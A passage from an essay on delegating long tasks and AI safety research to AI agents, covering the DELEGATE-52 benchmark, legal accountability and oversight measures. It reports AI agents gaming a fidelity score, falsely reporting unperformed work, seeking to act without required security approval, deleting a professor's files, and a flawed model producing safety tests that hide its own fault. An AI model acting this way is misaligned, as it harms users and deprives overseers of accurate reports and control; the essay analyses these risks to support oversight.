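After the paper attracted a lot of discussion, its researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long jobs with little human checking, not a measure of a model's overall ability, task success or outcomes for users. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of how much these help.

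The scores are also becoming dated. All the tested models came out by spring 2026, and newer ones may do much better, since progress had been fast until then. After 20 edits, GPT-4o scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%.

Low fidelity on DELEGATE-52 doesn't show that a model has the wrong objective. The models may have been unable to reproduce long documents accurately, which would fit their worse results on longer ones. The user loses the same amount on a single job either way, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Shorter documents or a more capable model should help if the problem is a lack of ability, but if the objective is wrong, a more capable model might only make the damage harder to see.

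The score could also become a bad training objective. A model that left every document unchanged would score perfectly, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models had attempted the edits. They warn that a model trained on this score might learn to do nothing, or to attach a copy of the original to restore later.

### Research that is hard to check

People disagree most about delegating AI safety research to models. Researchers already give them some of this work, including auditing other models.

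Those who want to delegate more argue that safety research done only by people would fall further behind, because models already speed up the development of new models. Under the decision rule, leaving the research undone also has an expected loss, so delegation can be the better choice even when it goes wrong fairly often.

Supporters can also point to safety work that is easy to check. If a model reports a prompt that gets around a safeguard, anyone can try the prompt. Researchers can score an auditing agent on models with planted behaviours. The AI company employee who replied to Ryan Greenblatt's post also saw little sign that current models scheme.

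Critics reply that the most important questions have no such test. One such question is whether a training method will keep a much more capable model honest in situations nobody has tried. Experts disagree about questions like this, so a wrong answer with a persuasive argument could pass review. Greenblatt also found models weakest on this kind of work.

The stakes are also higher. If a missed flaw costs $100,000 instead of $5,000, and the other numbers stay the same, the check has to catch about 97% of flaws for delegation to break even. Few people would claim to catch that many when reviewing a conceptual argument.

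Mistakes in safety research can also lead to further mistakes. Suppose a model designs a safety test that misses a certain kind of fault. The next model has that fault, passes the test, and takes over the research. If the first model has the fault too, the new one is unlikely to discover what the test misses, and the developer will keep seeing good results while the problem remains.

Whether to delegate research to a model depends largely on how much of the work people can break into parts they can check, and on how much harm a delay would do. The case for delegation is strong when people can test the result directly, as they can with an attack meant to break a safeguard. It is much weaker when the result is a conclusion that a system is safe, because a model that missed a danger would write the same thing as one that correctly found none. Choosing which experiments to run falls in between,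 since a bad choice may waste months but usually does little direct harm.

### Who is answerable

A model can't pay damages or lose a licence, so the people who use its work may be held responsible for it. In June 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was.

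The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had also stood by the invented cases after others questioned them, which counted heavily against them. Searching a legal database would have exposed the fakes with very little effort.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance for uses it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. An ordinary code review would probably not be classed as high-risk.

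The European Commission's online edition of the Act's *Article 14* covers the design of these systems. Providers must let the people in charge of a system understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on its output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

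The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the system and generally keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

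A legal power to override a system helps only if the overseer can tell when to use it. Someone who sees only the agent's confident report has no reason to reject it. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, some companies offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight, but better proof would include a named reviewer, the conditions under which that person steps in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

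### Improving the odds

**Smaller tasks** should lower p. The user could give the reviewing agent ten files at a time and check each batch before assigning the next. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this. Without inspections, an early error makes errors more likely in the rest of the output. If an inspector finds and corrects the error, this effect stops at the next inspection.

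The argument for splitting up a task doesn't work when quality depends on the output as a whole. In a code review, a security flaw may arise only from the way file three uses file thirty, and an agent that sees ten files at a time could miss it. A user who splits up the review should add a separate task that checks how the files work together.

**Records of actions** can raise d, since an agent may report work that its log shows it didn't do. When one agent passes work to another, the second agent also needs a full record. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes an agent that has to send a summary to an outside company before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. An earlier note describes the approval as a formality. The agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

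In the study, restoring the full record of the earlier judgement reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. A user who divides a job among several agents should therefore pass on the original findings and restrictions, not just a summary of them.

**Reversible steps** reduce the loss L. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. If the agent had been able to change only a copy, the same mistake would have done the professor very little harm. In the earlier example, reducing the loss from $5,000 to $1,000 would make delegation worth $120 on average, even if the check catches only 20% of flaws.

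Nobody can take back a leaked password or an email that someone has read, so a person should approve each irreversible step. Users also need to keep old versions of documents for a long time, because they may not notice that a document is corrupted until the agent has edited it many more times.

**Spot checks** work well against widespread shortcuts. Suppose the agent wrote confident entries for fifteen of the forty files without reading them properly. If the user picks five entries at random and reviews those files independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one is among the fifteen. The user should pick them after the agent has finished, so the agent can't take extra care over those files.

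If only one entry is wrong, the chance of picking it falls to 12.5%. Spot checks are therefore unlikely to catch the rare, severe errors that caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52. A crude check of everything may work better. For the non-profit's accounts, a program could compare the number of entries and their total before and after every edit. This would catch a missing expense but not one in the wrong category.

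For the four hundred files in an unusual language, the user could first plant some known flaws in forty of them and run a trial on those. A reviewer who doesn't know where the flaws are would then check the agent's report. This would show roughly how often the agent misses flaws and how often the reviewer catches those misses. If the agent missed ten flaws and the reviewer caught six of them, the reviewer's detection rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 85%. That range includes 36%, the detection rate at which delegation breaks even with the costs in the earlier example, so the user would need a larger trial to decide whether to hand over the rest.
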